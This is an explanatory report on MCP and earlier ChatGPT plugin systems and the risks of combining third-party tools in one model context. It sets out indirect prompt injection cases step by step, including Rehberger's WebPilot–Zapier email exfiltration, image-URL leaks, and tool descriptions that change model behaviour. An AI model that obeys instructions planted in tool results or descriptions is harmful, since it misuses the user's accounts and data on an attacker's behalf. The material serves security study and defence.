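# How AI assistants came to share one design for third-party tools, and the security gaps that follow

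## How assistants use outside tools and why the tools share one context

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot are applications that hold a conversation with a user and pass it to a large language model, a program that reads a sequence of text and writes a continuation. A language model on its own produces only text, so it needs tools to look up today's fares or add an event to a calendar. Tools are functions outside the model that the assistant's software runs when the model outputs a request for them. The company behind the assistant writes some of these tools. Many others come from outside companies, such as travel sites and makers of office software, and a user links them to the assistant under a name like "connector" or "app".

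Many assistants now reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, released in November 2024 and that its competitors adopted over the following year. MCP sets the format of messages between an assistant and a tool, but according to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, each application decides how to use its language model and how to manage the text that the tools supply. Much of the trouble with third-party tools starts with those decisions.

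### One tool call, step by step

In MCP's vocabulary the assistant application is the host. A program that offers tools is an MCP server, and an outside company often runs it. The host creates a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server. The language model has no connection to any server. It exchanges text with the host and with nothing else, so every tool call goes through the same loop:

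1. The host asks each server which tools it offers. For every tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. The tool's developer writes all of this.
2. The host joins the lists from all the servers into one registry and places the descriptions in the model's context, the sequence of text that the model reads before it produces its next output.
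3. The user types a request. The model reads the context and, where a tool would help, writes a structured call in place of an ordinary answer. The call gives the name of the tool and a value for each input.
4. The host recognises the call, finds the server that offers the tool, and sends the call there. It may ask the user for approval first.
5. The server returns a result, usually text or structured data. The host adds the result to the conversation and hands the conversation back to the model, which either answers the user or writes another call.

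The model chooses when to call a tool, and the user may not see it happen. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call. It prescribes no particular form of user interaction, so a host can run some calls without asking and still conform to the specification.

### A flight tool and a calendar tool

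Suppose a user has linked a flight search tool from one company and a calendar tool from another. The user asks the assistant to find a flight to Barcelona in the third week of June, on a day with no meetings, and add it to the calendar. Both companies are honest and nothing goes wrong. By the end, the context contains the following text, in order.

| Order | Text in the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
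| 1 | Standing instructions for the assistant | The assistant's vendor |
| 2 | Description of the flight search tool | The flight company |
| 3 | Descriptions of the calendar tools (read events, add an event) | The calendar company |
| 4 | The request | The user |
| 5 | Call to read the events of that week | The model |
| 6 | Result: the events, with their titles and notes | The user, and anyone who sent the user an invitation |
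| 7 | Call to search for flights on the one free day | The model |
| 8 | Result: a list of flights and fare conditions | The flight company and the airlines |
| 9 | Call to add the chosen flight to the calendar | The model |
| 10 | Result: a confirmation | The calendar company |
| 11 | The answer | The model |

The flight company's description is still in the context when the model reads the user's meetings, and the meetings are still there when the model composes the flight search. Yet the flight company's server receives only a destination and a date, as the protocol's designers intended. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. It also makes the host responsible for combining the context from all its clients. The two companies' servers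 are therefore separate on the network, but the model reads text from both in the same context.

Designers put the tools' results in one shared context so that the assistant can use one tool's output in another. The date in the flight search (row 7) comes from the calendar result (row 6), and the calendar entry (row 9) comes from the flight list (row 8). Neither company had to write code for the other's tool. In ordinary software, a programmer would have to connect each useful pair of tools by hand. Here the model connects them by reading one tool's output and writing it into another tool's input.

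The Model Context Protocol's official guide to servers presents combining servers as the protocol's main attraction. Its worked example also concerns a trip to Barcelona, with a travel server, a weather server, and a third server for calendar and email. The model reads the user's calendar and past trips, searches for flights and hotels, checks the forecast, books the trip, adds it to the calendar and sends an email. The guide mentions in passing that a prompt template from the travel server can lead the model to call a tool on the weather server. The guide treats this as a convenience, which it is for a traveller, but it also means that one company's text can cause a call to another company's tool.

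Even a single company's tools depend on the shared context. Under the July 2026 text of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), sessions no longer stay open between calls. A shop's server that needs to remember a basket therefore returns an identifier in a tool result, and the model has to copy that identifier into each later call. If a host hid every earlier result from the model, the model could not supply the identifier and the basket would stop working, as would the holiday example.

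### One stream of text

The drawback of this arrangement is that the model reads all eleven rows as one sequence. The table's third column is there for the reader, and nothing forces the model to follow it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (which publishes its staff under partial names), compares the problem to one in databases in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. An attacker could once type a database command into a web form and have the database run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values users supply, so that the database can never interpret a value as a command. A language model has no such division. It receives both instructions and data as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from all the tokens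 so far.

Hosts do label each message with a role. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models behave, had five roles: platform (OpenAI itself), developer, user, assistant and tool. According to DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, a repost of that document, the application sets the role, the model cannot generate it, and the roles determine which instruction has priority in a conflict. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a trust-ordered policy for conflicts between system, developer, user and tool instructions. Tools rank last, so by default the model must treat any instruction inside a tool's output as information and must not carry it out, a rule that the essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes with approval.

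Much of the problem would disappear if models always kept to that rule, but the ranking is a tendency instilled by training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Training can strengthen the tendency considerably. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini, one of the company's smaller models, on conflicts of this kind, generating new attacks during training. Its average score for keeping to the hierarchy across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The trained model also reached the ceiling of an internal prompt injection test, though the attacks in that test did not adapt to the model. The remaining six points matter more than they would in most benchmarks, because an attacker can try many wordings and needs only one that works. Using a newer benchmark from July 2026, McCauley, Kan and Martin found that models still break the hierarchy. The blog post *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction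 Hierarchy Gap* (2026) reports that the gap is widest in coding tasks.

The hierarchy also gives all tools the same rank, a limit that better training would not remove. It ranks the user above the flight company and the calendar company, but it has no rule for what either company may do to the other.

### Injection, deputies and provenance

A stranger could send the user a meeting invitation with a sentence in the notes field telling the assistant to do something the user never asked for. The invitation would enter the context in row 6, as part of an accurate result from a legitimate tool. If the model follows the sentence, the stranger has carried out an indirect prompt injection, an attack in which the model obeys instructions hidden in content it reads. The attacker needs no access to the assistant. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi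 Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes tool results, web pages, emails and documents among the possible carriers of such instructions. A dishonest flight company could plant the same sentence in its search results or in its tool's description, which the model reads before the user has asked for anything.

The planted sentence is dangerous because the assistant has the right to read and change the user's calendar, and the flight company doesn't. An assistant that uses its access on the flight company's behalf is a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A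 user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for optional debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the file.

No component had malfunctioned. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and the system, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the debugging file, but without a token for the billing file, the user could not make the compiler write to it. An MCP tool call has nothing comparable. It contains the tool's name and inputs, but no field that records whose text prompted the call. David C thinks language models are a worse case in principle, because developers can redesign a compiler, whereas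 a model is "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker may get the model to use any tool it can access, and to limit the damage this could cause.

A record of who supplied each piece of text is called provenance. The host has part of this record because it can track which server returned each result, but the names of tools and servers may not be unique. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's name only has to be unique within its own server, so two companies may both offer a tool called "search". The host should distinguish them, for instance with a prefix, but it should not rely on the name a server gives itself, because another server may use the same one. Even a complete record of servers would attribute the stranger's invitation to the calendar company, because it would show which server returned the text and not who wrote it.

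Isolation stops one component from reading or influencing another except through a controlled channel. MCP's separate clients provide a form of isolation on the network, but there is usually much less inside the context. *Systematization of Knowledge*, a review of MCP security (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), found that many implementations keep context, metadata and executable instructions together without strong isolation.

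On a phone, the flight app and the calendar app run as separate processes with separate storage. If the flight app needs the user's calendar, it has to go through the operating system, which can reliably identify the app making the request and check whether the user gave it permission. In an assistant, every request for the calendar comes from the model, so the host cannot tell from the call whether the user's own words, the flight tool's description or a stranger's invitation led to it. Phones can still have confused deputies, as Tymshare's system did even though its operating system could identify the compiler. Separation also means that a flight app cannot look for a free day in the calendar unless its developer has written the code for that.

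### Trust, isolation and data flow

Three questions about such an assistant have separate answers, and a good answer to one can hide a bad answer to another.

The user in the example may have good reasons to trust both companies, and the assistant's vendor may have reviewed them before listing their tools. But neither the user's trust nor the vendor's review extends to the person who sent the invitation.

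Isolation concerns what one tool can do to another. If text from the flight tool gets the model to delete a meeting, isolation between the two tools has failed, even though no private information has left the calendar.

Data flow, meaning where information can travel, can expose private information even without an attacker. Suppose the user has a hospital appointment on the morning of the flight. The model might mention the appointment in a free-text field of the flight search to explain why the traveller needs a late departure. The flight company would then have medical information about the user, even though every party behaved well. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, to help prevent both accidental and malicious leaks.

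The number of ways one tool could influence another grows quickly as tools are added. With a flight tool and a calendar tool, each could influence the other, and the two directions need separate attention because the stakes differ. A tool that only searches for flights can do little harm if another tool's text misdirects it, while a calendar tool can delete things. For n tools from n developers, the number of ordered pairs is n × (n − 1). Ten tools give 10 × 9 = 90 pairs, and an eleventh adds 20 more. A vendor that examines each of the ten tools on its own tests none of the 90 pairs. These pairs are only possible routes for an attack, and most will never see one. The count also leaves out people who, like the stranger with the invitation, have no tool of their own and write into the context through somebody else's.

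## 2023 to 2024: each company builds its own plugin system

Before MCP, assistants could already call outside companies' tools, but each vendor connected them in its own way. OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, twenty months before Anthropic released MCP. Only a small set of users had access at first, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023).

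### The first designs

A ChatGPT plugin was a web service, run on the developer's own servers, with two files describing it. One file, the API specification, listed the requests the service accepted and the data each needed. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs can call.) The other, the manifest, contained the plugin's name, its login method and two descriptions, one shown to users choosing a plugin and one sent to the model.

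Users picked their plugins at the start of a conversation. ChatGPT then added the plugins' documentation to the model's context, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*. Users could choose up to three plugins per session, according to a guide from MIT Sloan, so one context could hold text from three outside companies. The rest of the process worked much like an MCP tool call does today.

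Twelve companies, including Expedia, Kayak, Slack and Zapier, joined first, and other developers could then join from a waitlist. OpenAI knew of some dangers because its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent emails or misuse the information they received. It limited its own two plugins so that the web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter had no internet access. A third-party plugin could do whatever its developer's service allowed, subject to OpenAI's rules and review.

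In June 2023 OpenAI gave programmers a similar mechanism, called function calling, for their own applications. The developer's own program acts as the host. It sends descriptions of the functions to the model and runs the ones that the model calls. Developers chose which companies' functions to combine and did not have to apply to a store. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) warned that untrusted data in a tool's output can instruct the model to take unintended actions. It advised developers to use trusted tools and to ask the user before an action with real consequences.

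GPT Actions followed in November 2023. GPTs are customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build without writing code, and an Action connects a GPT to an outside service. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023), a study of the plugin store, describes Actions as similar in structure to plugins. The main difference for security was that plugin users chose their own combinations of tools, whereas the maker of a GPT chose its Actions in advance. A GPT could have several Actions, so text from different companies could still end up in one conversation.

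Google was slower to open its assistant, Bard, to outside developers. It named outside partners in May 2023, but the Bard Extensions it released that September connected Bard to Google's own services, such as Gmail, Drive, Maps and YouTube. Bard could use several of them in one conversation. Excluding other developers removed the risk of a hostile tool description, but Bard could still encounter hostile text in emails, which anyone can send to a Gmail user.

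Microsoft adopted OpenAI's plugin format. It announced at its Build conference in May 2023 that it would support all the same plugins, according to *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on Embrace The Red. Outside developers could write one plugin for both companies' assistants. The shared format did not determine how many plugins a Microsoft assistant would run together, or what it would ask the user to approve. This was an early case of convergence, but Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so its decision was weak evidence of what rivals would do.

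### What the plugin store contained

Iqbal and colleagues made the most thorough study of these plugins. They downloaded the manifests of the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and later added a few more. They requested the API specification from each plugin's server, collected the privacy policies, and read the manifests and specifications by hand. If a plugin looked capable of harm, they installed it in ChatGPT and tested it. The work ran until 31 July.

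They also drew up a taxonomy of attacks. They started from known attacks on websites, phones and smart-home devices, worked out what each party in the plugin system could do to the others, then added and removed attacks based on what they found in real plugins. The taxonomy lists sixteen attacker goals, grouped by the two parties involved. For twelve of these goals, they found at least one plugin with the relevant capability.

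| Parties | Attacker's goal | Plugins with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate users | 37 |
| | Collect users' data | 35 |
| | Take over a user's account elsewhere | 27 |
| | Take over a user's computer | 2 |
| | Refuse service to users | 2 |
| | Overload a plugin (the user attacks) | 1 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the model's session | 6 |
| | Divert requests meant for a plugin (the platform attacks) | 1 |
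| | Pollute the model's training data | 1 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| | Capture another plugin's requests | 12 |
| | Influence what another plugin receives | 2 |

The numbers count plugins that could have done these things, not actual attacks. Iqbal and colleagues stress that the risks may be unintentional, arising from bugs, poor security practice or vaguely defined interfaces. They found, for instance, two plugins called Upskillr with the same code but different developers. A copy like that could collect data from users who meant to install the original. The apparent duplicate did not respond when they tested it, and they could not tell whether its developer meant harm.

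Several plugins in the first group were risky simply because of what they offered to do. ChatSSHPlug, which managed users' servers, asked for the password or private key. PDF Exporter turned conversations into documents, so it received their contents, which in the test included login credentials. The description of Magic, a travel plugin, told ChatGPT that it did not need to ask for personal information such as a name or email address. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health issues, then asked it to arrange a trip. ChatGPT sent Magic these details from earlier in the conversation, even though the plugin's developer had tried to limit what it collected.

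The best evidence that a plugin could change the model's behaviour outside its own task comes from AMZPRO, which helped sellers write product descriptions for Amazon. The plugin's own description told ChatGPT to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the language of the question, as the researchers showed by recording a conversation without the plugin. With AMZPRO enabled, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English, even though it never called the plugin. Replying in the wrong language does little harm, but the plugin's developer had changed how ChatGPT behaved when the user wasn't using the plugin.

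Evidence of one plugin taking business from another is more mixed. Expedia wrote in its plugin's description that ChatGPT should always use the plugin for travel questions. When the researchers enabled it alongside plugins from Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which one the user preferred. They don't report a test without that instruction, so ChatGPT might have chosen Expedia anyway. In another test, they enabled plugins from the beauty retailer Tira and from Jio, a third-party service that also sold Tira's products. They said they wanted to shop from Tira, and ChatGPT sent the request to Jio. The study has no worked example for the last row of the table, in which one plugin alters what another receives, although that row is the closest to the problem of tools influencing one another.

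OpenAI thanked the researchers for their report but decided the issues did not pose a security risk to its platform. The researchers disagreed. At least one plugin developer told them it had reported a problem to OpenAI, which could have fixed it but had not.

The researchers considered submitting a malicious plugin to test OpenAI's review but decided against it because real users might have installed it. The study therefore does not show how many hostile plugins the review would have caught. Its main design recommendation was to run each plugin in a separate sandbox and use a defined protocol to pass information between sandboxes. SecGPT, later renamed IsolateGPT, implemented this idea in 2024.

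### A web page that operates a plugin

An attacker could exploit plugins without building one. In February 2023, a month before the plugin launch, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, by Greshake and co-authors, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". The paper showed that text hidden in a web page could change how Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved towards the person reading the page. With plugins, such text could also lead the model to act on the user's accounts.

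In May 2023, the programmer Simon Willison saw his first injection against a ChatGPT plugin in the wild. His post *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* describes instructions deliberately added to the end of a video's transcript, which took effect when a plugin fetched the transcript for a summary. Rehberger then found that text read through one plugin could trigger another. When he had ChatGPT open a web page, text on the page led it to search for flights with the Expedia plugin, though he hadn't asked for flights. He suggested calling this cross-plugin request forgery in a post also titled *ChatGPT Plugins*.

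The name is adapted from cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, which accepts it because the visitor is logged in there. In Rehberger's version, ChatGPT replaces the browser as the confused deputy.

A flight search is harmless, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more access. Zapier's plugin could read a user's email once the user had authorised it. His demonstration, which Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, reported on 19 May, went as follows:

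1. The attacker places instructions on a web page.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to read the page, and ChatGPT fetches it with WebPilot, a browsing plugin.
3. The model follows the instructions and calls Zapier, which returns the user's latest email.
4. The model summarises the email in 20 words and adds the summary to a web address that the attacker controls.
5. The model calls WebPilot to open that address. The attacker's server receives the summary as part of the request.

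WebPilot fetched the requested pages, and Zapier returned an email to an assistant the account holder had authorised. The attack also worked for anyone who didn't own a page but could write on it, for example by leaving a comment. The attack was a proof of concept, and Rehberger reported no victims.

Zapier responded quickly by adding a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in, though this protected only Zapier's users. Rehberger explained on Embrace The Red that without the login requirement, an attacker could also instruct ChatGPT to open the confirmation link.

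OpenAI left the fix to plugin developers too. It added a rule that the store would reject plugins that acted without asking the user, but Rehberger doubted that anyone enforced it. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, he counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another without the password. He sampled a few of the 51 and found more that were vulnerable, though he gave no rate. Through one of them, Chat with Code, a malicious page could make all of a user's private GitHub code repositories public. He had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times and received little response.

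Then a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted to GitHub "by itself". Chat with Code and a plugin for reading links were both enabled, and the post seems to have been an accident with no attacker involved. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a site popular among programmers, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code for not asking users to confirm actions. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* notes that other plugins remained vulnerable. It adds that OpenAI's rule of asking before an action does not protect a plugin that only reads, since the model can send what it has read to the attacker by another route.

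One such route needed no second plugin, because ChatGPT displayed images in its answers by fetching them from the web. A model under an attacker's influence could put private text into an image's address, and the text would leak when ChatGPT loaded the image. Rehberger reported this on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI told him that the behavior was a feature and that the company planned no changes. OpenAI partially fixed the problem in December, but Willison called the fix "half-baked" because the iPhone app did not have it yet.

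### The login flaws of March 2024

On 13 March 2024 Salt Security, an API security company, published three flaws of an older kind. They were in how users installed plugins and logged in to them, and an attacker could exploit them without placing any instructions in the model's context.

One flaw, in ChatGPT itself, let an attacker send a victim a link that installed a malicious plugin on the victim's account without confirmation. OAuth guards against this with a random value. The site that starts a login sends the value out and checks that the same one comes back, so that nobody can complete a login that someone else began. TechTarget reported that ChatGPT had used a value an attacker could guess. Salt wrote that once the plugin was installed, the victim's messages may be forwarded to the attacker. This is more accurate than SecurityWeek's report that any message the victim typed would be,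 because a plugin received only what the model put in its requests.

PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, had a flaw that attackers could exploit without the victim clicking anything. It did not properly check who was requesting a login code, so an attacker could submit another user's identifier and receive that user's code. For users of AskTheCode, a plugin built with PluginLab, this could give the attacker access to their private GitHub repositories. The remaining flaw affected several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI. OAuth sends a user's credentials to a return address after login, and these plugins let an attacker change that address with a specially crafted link.

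Salt had reported the problems in July and September 2023, and they were fixed before publication, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT 0-click plugin exploit risked leak of private GitHub repos*. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024) classes them as a hazard rather than an incident because no exploitation had been reported. Keeping each plugin's text separate in the context would not have prevented any of the three problems.

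### Why the plugins closed, and what outlived them

OpenAI announced that users would be unable to start new conversations with ChatGPT plugins from 19 March 2024, and that existing ones would end on 9 April. The forum post *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins* gives the same dates and links to OpenAI's notice.

OpenAI attributed the closure to the success of GPTs. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes its claim that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins and included improvements that plugin users had requested. Low demand probably mattered as well. Gizmodo recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an interview that plugins lacked product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them in that form. OpenAI later asked for the article about the interview to be taken down. Altman's remark matched the experience of Willison, who wrote in *ChatGPT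 plugins don't have PMF* that he used OpenAI's own browser and code interpreter every day but no third-party plugin regularly. He quoted another blogger, Matt Rickard, who thought that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website. OpenAI did not cite security as a reason for the closure, and Actions kept much of the plugin design.

The store, the manifest file and the limit of three plugins disappeared. (OpenAI's release notes of August 2026, *ChatGPT Business* (2026), use the word "plugin" again, for a tool that reads and sends Apple Messages.) The companies' separate formats disappeared later. OpenAI had predicted in its launch announcement that open standards would emerge and was working on one itself, but the standard its competitors eventually shared came from Anthropic.

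Other parts of the 2023 designs are still in use. MCP servers and ChatGPT Apps, which OpenAI introduced in October 2025, supply descriptions written for the model, as plugin manifests did. The model still requests a tool in the structured form popularized by function calling, and tools from several companies can still share one conversation. Developers still run their own servers, so they can change a tool after a vendor has reviewed it. OpenAI had threatened to remove plugins that changed, while Iqbal and colleagues wanted the platform to host the plugins' code so that it could review each update. However, OpenAI required each plugin's developer to build the step that asks the user for confirmation, whereas MCP recommends that the host provide it, which is closer to the platform-level protection Rehberger had asked for.

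## November 2024 to December 2025: competitors adopt the same protocol

Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, seven months after OpenAI had shut down ChatGPT's plugins. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explained that each new data source needed its own custom connector, which made connected systems hard to expand. The specification was open for anyone to implement, and by the end of 2025 Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had done so.

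### The protocol as launched

According to Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), MCP's designers took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which standardises how development tools support programming languages. MCP has separated host, client and server from the start. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, an existing format in which one program sends another a request and gets back a result or an error.

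When a client connects to a server, each declares which optional features it supports. In the Model Context Protocol's published message flow, the client requests the list of tools with "tools/list" and runs a tool with "tools/call". The server may also notify the client that its tools have changed. The client then requests the list again, so a tool's description can change in the middle of a conversation.

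When a tool fails, perhaps because a booking site is down, the server reports the failure inside an ordinary tool result (Model Context Protocol, 2024). The error message is therefore more text from the server that the model may read. Servers can also offer data and ready-made prompts. Through a feature called sampling, a server can request that the host run the model on the server's behalf. The launch specification required users to approve every such request and recommended that they control which results the server sees.

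A server can be local or remote. For a local server, the client starts a program on the user's computer and exchanges text with it directly. A remote server runs separately, can handle many clients, and communicates over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Model Context Protocol defined both kinds of connection, but Anthropic began with local servers in its Claude Desktop app and said toolkits for remote ones would follow soon. A program on the user's computer normally runs with the user's permissions, so a hostile local server could read the user's files without any help from the model, while a remote server has only what the host sends it.

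### 4,000 connectors or 1,004 implementations

Suppose four assistants each need to work with 1,000 services. If each assistant has its own format, every service needs a connector for every assistant, which makes 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each assistant implements the host's side once and each service implements the server's side once, which makes 4 + 1,000 = 1,004 implementations. Adding a fifth assistant would then take one more implementation instead of 1,000 more connectors.

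MCP saves work only if competitors adopt it too. If Claude had been the only assistant to use it, 1,001 implementations would have been needed, one more than the 1,000 connectors Claude would have needed anyway. With two assistants, MCP requires 1,002 implementations instead of 2,000 connectors. Anthropic therefore had good reason to let anyone use the protocol. It probably also had more to gain than OpenAI, because a developer with time for only one connector would have written it for ChatGPT. Both points are inferences from the arithmetic, and Anthropic's announcement mentions neither.

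These totals count pieces of software and are a poor measure of hours of work. Developers still have to write the code that connects an MCP server to the service behind it, and test the server in each assistant. Without a shared protocol, most services would not have built all four connectors. Many would have supported only one or two assistants, so part of the protocol's benefit is that users of the other assistants get tools they would otherwise have lacked.

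### Who adopted MCP, and when

Microsoft was the first of the three big competitors to add MCP, a week before OpenAI.

| Date | Company | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2025 | Microsoft | First support in Copilot Studio, a product for building agents |
| 26 March 2025 | OpenAI | Support in its Agents SDK, with ChatGPT's desktop app and the API to follow |
| By 10 April 2025 | Google | Planned support for Gemini models and their SDK |
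| 19 May 2025 | Microsoft | Early preview of support in Windows 11 |
| May 2025 | Google | Gemini API and SDK compatible with MCP tools |
| 29 May 2025 | Microsoft | General availability in Copilot Studio |
| 9 December 2025 | Anthropic | Transfer of MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation |
| 10 December 2025 | Google | MCP support for Google's own services |

(An SDK, or software development kit, is a package of ready-made code for programmers.)

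Microsoft gives both Copilot Studio dates on its blog. Willison (2025) reproduced OpenAI's announcement on the day it appeared. Google's first statement was a social media post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* quotes the post, and Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025) reported it on 10 April. Google (2025) announced the working version at its I/O conference in May. Microsoft did not move MCP support in Windows to a public preview until its Ignite conference later in the year, according to Thurrott's *Ignite 2025* (2025).

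Most of these announcements concerned products for programmers and businesses. In March, OpenAI said only that support in the ChatGPT desktop app was coming. Adopting the protocol could also mean two different things. In the spring, Google let programs built on Gemini call other companies' MCP servers. In December, it added the protocol to its own services so that other companies' agents could call them (Bachman and Berenberg, 2025, *Announcing Model Context Protocol (MCP) support for Google services*).

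The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP to it. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project, and the payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent. According to the foundation's launch announcement (2025), its top-tier members were those three companies, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. The announcement lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted MCP, but does not specify which versions had done so or which parts of the protocol each product supported.

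### Why competitors chose Anthropic's protocol

The best-documented reason competitors adopted MCP is that it came with tools that others had already built. Anthropic released servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems on the first day, and said its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model was good at writing new ones. Microsoft cited the growing library of existing servers in *Introducing Model Context Protocol (MCP) in Copilot Studio*. Google said it had built MCP into its SDK for easier integration with a growing number of open-source tools. *Open Standard for Tool Use and Data Access Gains Momentum*, an article on OpenAI's decision, likewise stresses that the decision gave developers using OpenAI's models access to existing tools.

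Similar evidence supports lower cost as a reason for adopting MCP. When MCP left preview in Copilot Studio, Microsoft (2025) said it reduced the effort and cost of integration and maintenance. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, said in the foundation's announcement that MCP had begun as an internal project to solve a problem the company's own teams had. None of these companies published a measured saving, and product announcements are weak evidence of one. Still, Microsoft and Google had no reason to promote a protocol just because it was Anthropic's, and their stated reasons are consistent with the arithmetic.

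MCP was probably also easy for vendors to fit into their existing products. An MCP tool consists mainly of a name, a description and a list of inputs, which is close to what function calling had used since 2023. Copilot Studio copied these fields from each MCP tool into an "action". This explanation is an inference, but it would account for how quickly three companies with different products added support.

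The evidence for customer demand is thin. Sam Altman wrote that "people love MCP" when he announced OpenAI's support, but he gave no figures. He may have meant programmers, since the first OpenAI product to support MCP was a toolkit for them. It is also hard to tell whether they liked the protocol itself or the servers already available for it. Once OpenAI had joined, other companies had a further reason to follow. Dubach argues in *MCP vs A2A in 2026* that a contest between protocols is nearly over when the main competitor adopts yours. Google's announcement two weeks after OpenAI's fits that account, though Microsoft had made its decision before OpenAI's became public.

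Open licensing allowed competitors to adopt MCP but does not explain why they chose it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools* (2024) reported that MCP had an open-source licence from its first day, so OpenAI did not need a deal with Anthropic, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) called OpenAI's best-funded startup rival. Without such a licence, competitors would probably have hesitated. But any of them could have published its own open format, and an open licence is no reason to prefer one open format to another.

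Anthropic did not hand MCP over to the foundation until December, so neutral governance cannot explain the adoptions of March to May. It may, however, help keep the companies together. Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services said in the foundation's announcement that a vendor-neutral home let developers invest with confidence. But the foundation is neutral only among large companies. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, reports that founding platinum membership costs $350,000, which few makers of small tools could pay.

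### What 10,000 servers means

In its announcement, the foundation reported more than 10,000 published MCP servers, a little over a year after Anthropic launched the protocol with a handful of examples. The announcement does not explain who counted the servers or what qualified as published. A public list may contain abandoned experiments and several servers for the same service, and it would miss those that companies run privately for their own staff. The figure is fair evidence that many developers had written MCP servers, but it does not show how many people used them.

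Download counts measure the number of users even less accurately. A company's automated systems may download the same SDK every time they rebuild a program, while thousands of people can use a single remote server without downloading anything. The most useful number for judging the risks of a shared context would be the share of assistant users who had linked tools from more than one outside company, but it can't be calculated from server or download counts.

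### Separate connections, one context

The launch architecture included the principle that a server should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and Model Context Protocol (2026) still states it in the same words. It adds that the host keeps the full history and controls any interaction between servers. It also states that developers should be able to combine several servers seamlessly.

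An assistant can follow both principles and still let one company's text affect another company's tool. In the earlier example, the flight and calendar servers send their text to the host over separate connections, but the host puts it all in one context. If the flight tool's description led the model to include the user's other appointments in the search, the flight server would receive them without having read the conversation or connected to the calendar server. The isolation principle limits what a server can read for itself but doesn't cover what its text can cause the model to do.

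The principle also limits what servers receive to "necessary contextual information", but doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. In practice, the tool's developer decides which inputs to ask for, and the model fills them in. The launch document on tools sets no limit on what information developers may request through those inputs.

MCP does not require a shared context, because its architecture does not prescribe how the host combines the servers' text. A host could give each server's text to the model in a separate context, pass only selected values between them, and still conform to the protocol. ChatGPT and Bard had each combined several tools in one conversation since 2023, so the shared context is older than MCP. MCP made tools easier to connect. With more tools available, a user can link more of them, which increases the number of pairs of tools that could influence each other.

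### What the specification requires, and of whom

In specifications of this kind, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason. In the launch specification, these words have their special meaning only in capitals. The table sorts the launch documents' instructions for each side when an assistant uses tools.

| | Servers | Hosts and their clients |
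|---|---|---|
| Required | Declare that they offer tools; validate inputs; control access; limit the rate of calls; sanitise outputs | Nothing in the document on tools |
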